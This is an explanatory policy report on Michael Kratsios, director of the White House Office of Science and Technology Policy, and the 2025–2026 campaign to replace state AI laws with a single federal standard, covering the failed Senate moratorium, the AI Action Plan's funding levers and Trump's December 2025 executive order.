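# Michael Kratsios and the campaign for one federal AI standard in place of state laws

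## State AI laws and the failed moratorium, to July 2025

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), thinks any rules for artificial intelligence should be the same throughout the United States and Congress should stop the states from writing their own. "Having a patchwork of regulations across the entire country just doesn't make sense," he said on July 30, 2025, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Kratsios and his allies use "patchwork" to mean AI laws that differ from state to state.

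The position matters because the states have passed most AI laws. The lawyer Oliver Roberts noted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that there was still no comprehensive federal regulation of AI in March 2025. Overriding state laws would therefore remove most of the AI-specific law that companies face, unless Congress replaced it. Four weeks before Kratsios spoke, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip such an override from a budget bill.

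### Kratsios and his office

Kratsios joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became US chief technology officer in 2019, according to a short biography in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025). After Trump left office in 2021, Kratsios joined Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, as managing director. He returned to government in 2025 to run OSTP.

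The office advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the work of federal agencies. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot set aside state laws. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, later asked Kratsios what authority his role gave him over the states' ability to govern. Kratsios deferred, saying the Department of Commerce would do most of the work of deciding which state laws were too burdensome, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. He has also said that the executive branch can do little alone and that the real solution needs Congress.

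The Senate considered Kratsios's nomination in February 2025, before the fight over state AI laws began, and his written answers to senators did not mention those laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), he agreed to work on a "light-touch" legislative framework and favored a risk-based policy that would vary by sector and use. In the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), he praised federal AI standards as "a common framework" for industry, but he was describing technical standards accompanied by non-regulatory guidance. Such standards are voluntary and do not override state laws.

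### What preemption does to a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law under the supremacy clause in Article VI of the Constitution. To preempt state AI laws, Congress has to pass a statute, which can take quite different forms.

Suppose a state requires every company with a customer-service chatbot to tell customers at the start that they are talking to a machine, and to repeat the notice every hour. Congress could set a federal floor that requires the opening notice and lets states demand more, which would leave the whole state law in force. It could instead set a ceiling that requires the opening notice and forbids states to ask for anything further. Companies could then drop the hourly reminder, but federal law would still require the first notice. Or Congress could bar states from enforcing chatbot laws and enact no rule of its own. Companies would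 then owe customers no notice unless an older law required one.

A federal standard that states cannot exceed and a ban on state laws without a federal standard would both give companies a uniform national rule, so an argument for uniformity does not settle which of the two Congress should choose. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who voted against the 2025 ban, made the same distinction in 2026. Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take' on state AI preemption* (2026) quotes him as saying that putting down a federal standard was "a very different thing" from saying no to a bunch of state laws.

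### The state laws at issue

In March 2025, responding to OSTP's request for public comment on the administration's coming AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures that year. It offered voluntary data sharing with the federal government in return. By the time the House voted in May, the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* put the total at about 1,000, including local measures and those already enacted.

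These figures mostly count bills, many of which never pass, so they are a poor measure of what companies had to obey. But some bills had become law. California alone had 18 new AI laws taking effect in 2025, most of them aimed at particular uses of the technology.

Colorado had gone furthest, becoming in May 2024 the first state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act. The act covered developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them, when a system was "high-risk", meaning that it made or substantially shaped a decision about a person's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to essential government services. Both groups had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, age or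 disability. Developers had to give the businesses that bought their systems documentation of the systems' intended uses and known risks. Deployers had to run a risk-management program, carry out impact assessments and tell people when they were using a high-risk system to help make a decision about them. A person who received an adverse decision was entitled to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state attorney general could enforce the act.

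Those duties were originally due to begin in February 2026, so the best-known example of a burdensome state AI law did not yet apply to anyone during the fight in Congress. Colorado later changed the law.

### The moratorium and its versions

The ban on enforcing state AI laws, which both sides called the moratorium, began in the House as a single sentence in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's agenda. The original wording, quoted in Hung (2026), barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Before the floor vote, House Republicans narrowed the ban to laws regulating systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, IAPP reported. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22.

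The version that passed, section 43201(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, was still very broad. States could still pass AI laws but could not enforce them. The definition of an "automated decision system" included even an ordinary credit-scoring formula, because it covered any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making."

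The bill's exceptions were narrower than they look because it joined their conditions with "and." Criminal provisions aside, a state law was exempt only if it met all three: its primary purpose and effect was to ease the use of AI; it imposed no substantive requirement on AI beyond those in federal law or in general laws that treated comparable software the same way; and any fee it charged was reasonable and cost-based. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists exceptions for pro-innovation measures and for generally applicable laws as though they were separate. But a general consumer-protection statute does not exist to ease the use of AI, so its defenders would have had to argue that it did not "regulate" AI in the first place. Colorado's act would plainly have been unenforceable, and the section gave Coloradans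 no federal right to reasons or an appeal in its place. The section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize and secure its own computer systems with commercial AI.

In the Senate, the ban had to fit the rules of budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority pass a bill without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Byrd Rule excludes anything that is not properly a budget matter from such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban to make a state's federal funding depend on its AI laws. His June 5 text, reproduced in the advocacy group TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), kept the ten-year term and tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet service. It added $500 million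 to the program but made states that enforced AI laws ineligible for any of its money. It also dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the Senate parliamentarian had approved a revision that renamed the ban a "temporary pause." In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz described the revision as an optional $500 million program that would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that all $42.45 billion was still at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that they were still arguing about this on June 30.

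By then Cruz had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Their draft, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that took a share of the new $500 million. The draft supports part of what each side said on the disputed point. A state could decline the new money and keep its AI laws. But if it accepted the money and then enforced a law the pause covered, federal officials could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the draft did not limit that phrase to the new money.

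The compromise also loosened the exceptions. It changed one of the "ands" to "or," so a generally applicable law no longer had to have the promotion of AI as its purpose. The draft gave examples of carve-outs, the classes of state law that a preemption proposal leaves in force: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Such laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden." The draft did not define that phrase, so states and companies would have had to fight over it in court. Colorado's act, written specifically for AI, fell outside the carve-outs.

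### The arguments and the vote

The main arguments for the moratorium concerned cost and scale. Roberts warned that companies might have to meet 50 different safety standards and report to as many agencies, while China was closing the gap in AI. He also argued that California, home to the leading developers, could in effect set policy for everyone else. His example was SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large AI models liable under testing standards he considered ambiguous. The California legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after eight Democratic members of Congress urged him to.

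This is a reasonable argument for a single national rulebook. It supported the moratorium only if Congress would write that rulebook once state laws were blocked, and most of the opposition came from doubt that it would. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother in a group of parents whose children had died after online harms, said that without federal action the moratorium gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity," PBS News reported.

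State officials of both parties objected on grounds of consumer protection and state sovereignty. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributes the outcome to those two arguments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, along with organizations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. State legislators also turned against the measure over time, according to News From The States.

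Americans for Responsible Innovation treated both the House ban and the Senate's funding condition as limits on states' efforts to govern AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2025), a science policy group, noted that Trump officials had repeatedly called public trust essential to innovation, and argued that making states choose between broadband money and their AI laws put that trust at risk.

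Blackburn abandoned the compromise on the evening of June 30. She told MeriTalk that the language could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She did not reject preemption itself, but held that Congress could not block the states until it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and on privacy that included preemption. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment whose operative text, in their draft, was "Strike section 40012."

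The Senate took up the amendment during an all-night series of votes. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on July 1, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 at 4:24, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. The House accepted the Senate's bill on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the deal behind it collapsed, and other senators may well have voted the same way because it was going to fail anyway. Blackburn wanted federal law to override state law eventually, and Cantwell welcomed the vote as a chance to work on a national framework. Senators who gave reasons tended to object to blocking state laws before Congress had acted, which left room for another attempt that included a federal standard.

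Kratsios's own role is hard to trace. The White House had urged Congress to consider the ban, according to the American Institute of Physics. A limited search found no remarks by Kratsios on the moratorium while Congress was debating it, though he may have made some. The earliest statement it found from him on state laws is from July 30, a week after the administration published its AI Action Plan, when he said preemption was "mostly in their court instead of ours," referring to Congress.

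## Kratsios's case for uniform rules, July to October 2025

### The startup argument

Kratsios spoke on July 30 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where an interviewer asked what the administration wanted to do about state laws now that the moratorium had failed. His answer, transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), was mostly about small companies. He said a startup with a new use for AI may face one law in California and another in Colorado, and that complying with both is "really hard." Companies worth trillions of dollars "probably have enough lawyers to figure it out," but smaller ones probably can't, "and it's not fair to them." He concluded that "if we do have AI regs they should be uniform across the country."

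On September 10 he made much the same case to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz asked him why laws like those in California and Colorado threatened innovation. According to Hendrix's transcript, Kratsios replied that a patchwork "gives more power to large technology companies that have armies of lawyers." This went further than his July argument that state laws cost startups money, because it implied that they also protect the biggest companies from competition.

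Kratsios did not estimate the costs on either occasion, but a hypothetical example shows how they would affect small and large companies differently. If complying with one state's AI law cost a company $100,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork, and each further state with a different law added $50,000, laws in ten states would cost it $550,000 a year. A startup with $2 million in annual revenue would spend more than a quarter of it on compliance. A company with $200 billion in annual revenue would spend less than a thousandth of one percent. Even if its many products made compliance a hundred times as expensive, the share would be about 0.03 percent.

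So Kratsios is right that fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. It is less clear how much uniformity would help. In the example, one federal law as demanding as a single state's would cut the startup's bill to $100,000. Blocking the state laws without enacting a federal one would cut it to zero, but so would a small-company exemption in each state law, which needs no preemption. The $50,000 figure may also be too high, since a company that can reuse one state's paperwork in the next would pay much less.

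On September 29, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gives smaller companies lighter duties or none. It covers only "frontier developers," companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The startup in the example would have no duties under the law, and neither would one that only built an app on another company's model.

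Kratsios had already attacked the 10^26 figure, which the Biden administration used in its 2023 executive order on AI. He told the CSIS audience that some think tank had pulled it "out of thin air" and that more than 33 models already exceeded it, though he gave no source for the count. A fixed computing threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper, but SB 53's revenue test would keep the heaviest duties off a small company.

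Colorado's act fits Kratsios's argument better than SB 53 does. It exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessments and the risk-management program, but it did not exempt small developers in the same way. A five-person company selling résumé-screening software would have had to produce the same kinds of documentation as a large one.

Cruz told Kratsios that Colorado's law made large technology companies report to the attorney general any AI user whose actions could create a "disparate impact," a difference in outcomes between groups. He called disparate impact a radical liberal theory. The law did cover unlawful differences in impact, but its reporting duty concerned AI systems rather than individual users. A developer had to warn the attorney general and the businesses using its high-risk system if it learned that the system had caused, or probably caused,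 algorithmic discrimination. Kratsios did not correct Cruz's description and called the law "a very good example of why we need to do preemption."

This objection to Colorado's duties is different from the argument about lawyers, which concerns differences between state laws. Only the argument about differing laws supports uniformity, because someone who thinks the duties themselves are wrong would dislike them just as much in a federal law. Kratsios moved between the two complaints at the hearing without separating them.

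### What a federal standard would contain

On July 23, the day the administration published its AI Action Plan, Trump called for "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states," according to Spokane Public Radio's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). Kratsios cited that speech as the administration's position, but he opposes a general AI law. At CSIS he criticized the European Union for writing one set of AI rules for every industry. He wants the Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI in medical diagnosis and the Department of Transportation to regulate it in cars, because they know those fields. He pointed out that vehicle safety regulators started work before cars had much electronics in them, and adapted. He granted that people might doubt whether the agencies understood AI well enough, but thought they did and would improve.

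The two positions are compatible if "one standard" means the same rules in every state. AI diagnosis and self-driving cars would have different rules, but each set would be the same in Ohio and Oregon. Sector-specific rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may explain both leases and viruses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, but in 2025 no federal agency had the job of approving or inspecting general-purpose models before release. SB 53 applies directly to the developers of such models.

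At the September hearing, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, tried to find out what Kratsios would put in a national law. He suggested periodic impact assessments, disclosures to users about what a model can do, ways to identify AI-generated content, and privacy protections for some training data. Kratsios answered that regulation should be "use case and sector specific, not broad and sweeping." Hickenlooper objected that the public's ability to tell what is AI seemed more general. Kratsios agreed that it was important to keep funding research on identifying AI content, but he didn't endorse a requirement to label it.

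When discussing the most capable models, Kratsios mostly talked about testing. He said at CSIS that the federal government is responsible for evaluating whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that its national laboratories have the experts to do it. But he didn't want those risks to be "the dominant driving force" of AI policy. He wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to work out how to measure models reliably, and suggested that Congress could give the center a basis in law. In September he told Hickenlooper that the science of evaluating models was still incomplete.

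Taken together, Kratsios's 2025 statements describe a national standard made up of existing agencies' rules and voluntary ways of measuring models. It would place no new obligations on developers. If Congress preempted state law on that basis, the duties in SB 53 would disappear and nothing comparable would replace them.

Kratsios agreed to work with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill she had written with the Republican John Thune to set guardrails for riskier uses of AI. He also told Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the moratorium compromise in June, that online privacy was "critically important." Blackburn reminded him that Congress had tried for 13 years to pass a privacy standard. She said states had played such a large part in protecting creative work because Congress had proved incapable of doing it.

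### The Action Plan's two levers

The Plan addressed state laws without waiting for Congress. Its text in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), says AI-related federal funds should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds." The same sentence says the federal government should not interfere with "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive ..." The Plan defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent." Kratsios did not call state laws "burdensome" at CSIS or the Senate hearing.

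The first of its two levers was a funding condition. The White House budget office was to work with agencies that run AI-related discretionary programs, in which the agency has some choice about who gets the money. As far as existing law allowed, those agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award."

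If an agency offered grants to test AI tutors in public schools, a state ban on AI tutors would make a grant useless there, and few people would object if the agency spent the money elsewhere. If a state only required the tutor to tell pupils it is a machine, the grant would still work, but an official who disliked the rule could decide that complying with it "may hinder" the project. The Plan does not specify how much hindrance is too much.

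Opponents called this the moratorium under a different name, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s AI Action Plan targets states with ‘burdensome’ regulations* (2025). Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought it was worse in one way. The moratorium was "not good, but it's clear," he said in StateScoop's *Defeated state AI moratorium finds new life in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), whereas the Plan created "an arbitrary standard" that could put any discretionary grant program under review. He thought broadband and education money might be at risk. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union feared that agencies would use the Plan to punish states for political reasons.

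Concern about agency discretion extended beyond the left. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House’s pro-innovation artificial intelligence ‘action plan’* warned that agencies could reward or penalize states "at their own judgment," and gave the example of $100 million in National Science Foundation money for AI research at universities.

Unlike the moratorium, the Plan would let a state keep enforcing all its AI laws, though the state might lose money for doing so. But legislators who don't know which laws would lose their state a grant may drop a bill to be safe, even if no agency ever withholds money. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that liked much of the Plan, told StateScoop that the administration was trying "from its soapbox" to make clear that it wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

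The Plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and the airwaves, to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The evaluation would not itself override state laws, but a finding of interference could be a first step toward claiming the power to preempt them. Venzke argued that the act gives the commission no jurisdiction over AI and that the commission could not preempt state AI laws even if they interfered with its work.

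That objection carries more weight because a supporter of preemption shares it. TechFreedom, a think tank, considers it necessary to override "counterproductive" state AI laws, but its *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority* predicts that courts would probably reject FCC preemption of laws that do not directly affect communications networks. Its senior counsel said preemption "must come from Congress, not the FCC." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025) expected lawsuits over both levers.

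Kratsios called the two levers "pretty niche" when the CSIS interviewer asked whether the administration was trying to do as much as it could through the executive branch. He said the "ultimate solution" would take Congress and some kind of bipartisan action. In his written testimony for the September hearing, *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), he asked for "the clear application of interstate commerce principles to prevent balkanized rulemaking." The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, so this was probably a request for legislation. Courts can also strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, but that route is less certain. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states.

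### Who decides which laws are prudent

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, pressed Kratsios on the undefined words at the September hearing. He read out a shortened version of the Plan's sentence and asked who would decide which state laws were prudent. Kratsios said the agencies funding the programs would. When Peters asked who in the agencies, Kratsios deferred to their secretaries. Peters said he couldn't find an answer in the policy. Kratsios replied, according to Hendrix's transcript, that the Plan "isn't a policy document" but "a set of recommended policy actions."

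Peters then used Michigan as a real example. He said its legislature had just voted by large bipartisan majorities to criminalize the use of AI for sexual exploitation, and that the state already had criminal laws against deepfakes, or realistic fabricated media, in political campaigns. He asked whether Kratsios would commit that Michigan would not lose federal funds over these laws. "I have no control over the budgets of individual agencies," Kratsios said, and suggested that Peters take it up with the relevant secretaries.

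The answer described OSTP's powers accurately but left out the White House budget office, which the Plan put in charge of the funding condition. Kratsios could have given his own opinion of the Michigan laws without controlling anyone's budget. Later in the hearing he gave his opinion of a similar federal law, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. He told Klobuchar that it was clearly on the right side of the line, so it would be odd if the administration punished Michigan for its law on sexual exploitation. The campaign deepfake laws are harder to classify because they restrict political speech, and nothing Kratsios said would help a legislator predict how an agency would treat them.

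### The request for comments on federal rules

The Plan gave OSTP one regulatory job of its own, to ask the public which federal rules were holding AI back. OSTP did so on September 26 in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with answers due by October 27. A request for information (RFI) is a public call for comments that binds neither the agency nor those who answer.

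For an administration known for cutting regulation, the notice is fairly moderate. OSTP wrote that realizing AI's benefits "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and needs policy frameworks, "both regulatory and non-regulatory," partly because they foster public trust and so speed up adoption. OSTP's main complaint was that older federal rules assume a human being is doing the work. It sorted the barriers into five kinds:

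- **Regulatory mismatch:** a requirement built around people does not suit AI, but the agency could often meet its purpose through a waiver, an exemption or a pilot program.
- **Structural incompatibility:** the law itself presupposes a human decision-maker and leaves no room for flexibility, so Congress or the agency would have to change it.
- **Lack of clarity:** existing law plausibly covers a use of AI, but companies have too little guidance on how to comply.
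- **Direct hindrance:** a rule targets AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal employees from using it on their work computers.
- **Organizational factors:** an agency lacks the skills, or the awareness, to use the flexibility it already has.

In its six questions, OSTP asked which AI activities federal rules were holding back, which rules were responsible, and which waivers or similar tools agencies were neglecting. It also asked how to change incompatible laws while preserving their aims, what kind of guidance would clear up uncertainty, and whether organizational problems were an obstacle. OSTP invited state governments, among others, to answer, but none of the questions concerned state laws.

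TechNet's *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comment from a trade group for technology executives, gives a good example of a mismatch. When a commercial truck stops on a highway, other than for traffic, federal rules require someone to set out warning devices in three places within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. In 2023, two companies, Aurora and Waymo, asked for permission to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead, and some operators have since received a temporary waiver. The beacons serve the same safety aim as the warning devices, and transport officials can judge whether they meet it.

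The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz announced at the September hearing, would create a general process for such waivers. A company could ask for a two-year waiver or modification of a federal regulation, under a written agreement that made it responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. OSTP would run the program. Kratsios supported the idea, though he told Maria Cantwell that the agencies had the power to approve or reject requests. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, doubted that OSTP was the right place for the program. The waivers would cover only federal rules, so companies would still face different laws in different states.

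Several business and conservative groups used the RFI to talk about state laws anyway. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained of "conflicting state-level laws" in its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a letter with the same title as OSTP's notice, Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked for a moratorium on new AI regulations until the country had a consistent national framework. It repeated the argument that differing rules could hurt startups most, and claimed that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority," which is hard to accept because the measure was meant to stop states from regulating.

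TechNet was more specific about the burden, writing that states define terms such as "high-risk AI" differently, so a company with a single national product has to design several compliance programs. It wanted a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, until federal standards existed, but would let states address high-risk consumer applications where no existing rule applied. This fits poorly with the startup argument, because few small companies develop frontier models. The main beneficiaries would be the firms that, by Kratsios's account, can already afford the lawyers. State laws on hiring or lending software, which are more likely to trouble a startup, could survive.

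Consumer and privacy groups rejected the premise of the request. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to treating existing laws as a hindrance when they protect the people AI affects. *Comment on OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025), by the consumer advocacy organization Public Citizen, points out that American AI companies had reached record valuations under the current rules. The group asked for a federal safety framework with testing before release and independent audits for high-impact systems. It wrote that federal standards should be "a floor, not a ceiling," so that states could respond quickly to new harms.

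TechNet also wanted the federal government to write national standards for testing AI. The two groups disagreed about whether a state could require more once those standards existed, and about whose laws should apply until then.

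## From executive order to legislative proposal, November 2025 to March 2026

After the moratorium failed in July, its supporters turned to another bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets annual defense policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto, led a late push to add preemption to the bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

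Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that the measure's contents were still unclear when the attempt collapsed. Opponents had objected without waiting for a text. In November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders opposing preemption. In a November 26 letter, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, opposed both the defense-bill measure and an executive order that the White House was reportedly drafting.

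On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He said supporters were still looking at other places. Josh Hawley called it "a terrible provision" and was glad it was dropped. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described a bipartisan opposition that included state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions. Trump signed the executive order on December 11.

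### What the December order could do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order as printed in the Federal Register, opens with Kratsios's argument that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." It adds two complaints he had not stressed in 2025, that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

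An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. An executive order mostly tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. State AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Trump's order directed agencies to sue, withhold money and search existing statutes for power to preempt state laws, while two advisers drafted a bill.

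**Lawsuits.** The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department established it in a memo dated January 9, according to S&P Global. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law made the first argument harder to win, and the second was weak because there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. The task force may also sue on any other ground the attorney general thinks valid.

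The executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and name the onerous ones. The order does not define "onerous," but it says the list must at least include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, presumed that Colorado's act would be on the list. California's SB 53 was an obvious candidate under the disclosure criterion because it makes large developers publish their safety frameworks.

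Commerce also had until March 11 to make states with laws on the list ineligible for "non-deployment funds" from BEAD, the broadband program that Ted Cruz had tried to use in June. These funds are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. The administration had cut construction costs sharply, leaving more than $20 billion, nearly half the program, according to an estimate in *New BEAD* by the telecommunications blog POTs and PANs.

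The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement by March 11 explaining when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants accurately and a state makes the developer adjust the scores because one group does worse. Under the order's theory, the adjusted scores deceive employers, so the developer cannot obey the state without breaking federal law. But Colorado's act requires reasonable care against unlawful discrimination and does not require anyone to falsify a score. The policy statement would also be only the commission's reading of the statute, which a court could reject.

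The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This was the only part of the order that pointed toward a new federal duty for model developers. The commission's 90 days would start only after Commerce published its list.

The Commerce Department missed its deadline. On March 6, the head of the agency that runs BEAD said the agency was taking more time on the rules for leftover funds, according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the list, the broadband condition and the Federal Trade Commission's statement had not appeared by April 24. In mid-June, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued a state or withheld money from it over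 an AI law, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

The threat had some effect even while the guidance defining an onerous law was still pending. Louisiana legislators halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband money, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Louisiana seems to have been atypical, since state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP.

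### A broader funding condition

The order also requires agencies to determine whether they can attach conditions to their discretionary grants. To qualify, a state would have to refrain from passing an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already had such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

The order goes well beyond the AI Action Plan, which covered state rules that might hinder the project a grant was paying for. Suppose a state with a law on AI in hiring wants a three-year federal grant to test AI tutors. Under the Plan, an official would have had to argue that the hiring law somehow hindered the tutoring project. Under the order, the official could ask the state to stop enforcing the hiring law for three years because it conflicts with national policy. The order also drops the Plan's assurance about states'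 rights to pass "prudent" laws.

The grant agreement would in effect be a small moratorium, lasting as long as the grant. An agency can set only the conditions that Congress has allowed, so the order tells agencies to "determine whether" they may impose these. The order is firmer on broadband, where it requires Commerce to exclude states "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," but it puts less money at risk than Cruz's June 5 text, which covered the whole program.

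State officials of both parties disputed the president's power to do this. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said an executive order "can't preempt state legislative action." The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that officials were worried in California, which has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state. The same month, New York nevertheless enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models.

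### The January hearing

Kratsios defended the order on January 14, 2026, before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee. In his written statement for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), he asked for "regulatory clarity and certainty" without mentioning state laws, but the members soon raised them.

The chairman, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted Congress to go first and define what belongs to interstate commerce, where only federal rules would apply. States would be free to experiment outside that area. Obernolte read the order as an acknowledgment that this needed Congress, and asked Kratsios where to draw the line between federal and state authority.

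In Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Kratsios repeated his argument about startups, calling 50 sets of rules "anti-innovation," and listed the order's exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' purchase and use of AI. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* noted that he did not say what the national standard would cover or when the recommendations would be ready.

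The exemptions limit only the bill that Kratsios and Sacks were to draft, as Kratsios himself said. IAPP overstated them when it reported, in its account of the hearing, that the order would not touch state laws on these subjects. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one, though the White House has said it would not target laws that protect children. MeriTalk pointed out that deepfake laws had no exemption, which left Gary Peters's September question about Michigan's laws unanswered.

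Don Beyer asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria for an onerous law. "I think it's a process to be determined," Kratsios replied, adding that "it sits at Commerce." Commerce had the final say, but the order required it to consult Kratsios under his second title, assistant to the president for science and technology. Five weeks into a 90-day review, he could have described the criteria he favored. Beyer offered examples, including Colorado's rules on hiring and a New York requirement to disclose chatbots, but Kratsios did not say whether any was onerous.

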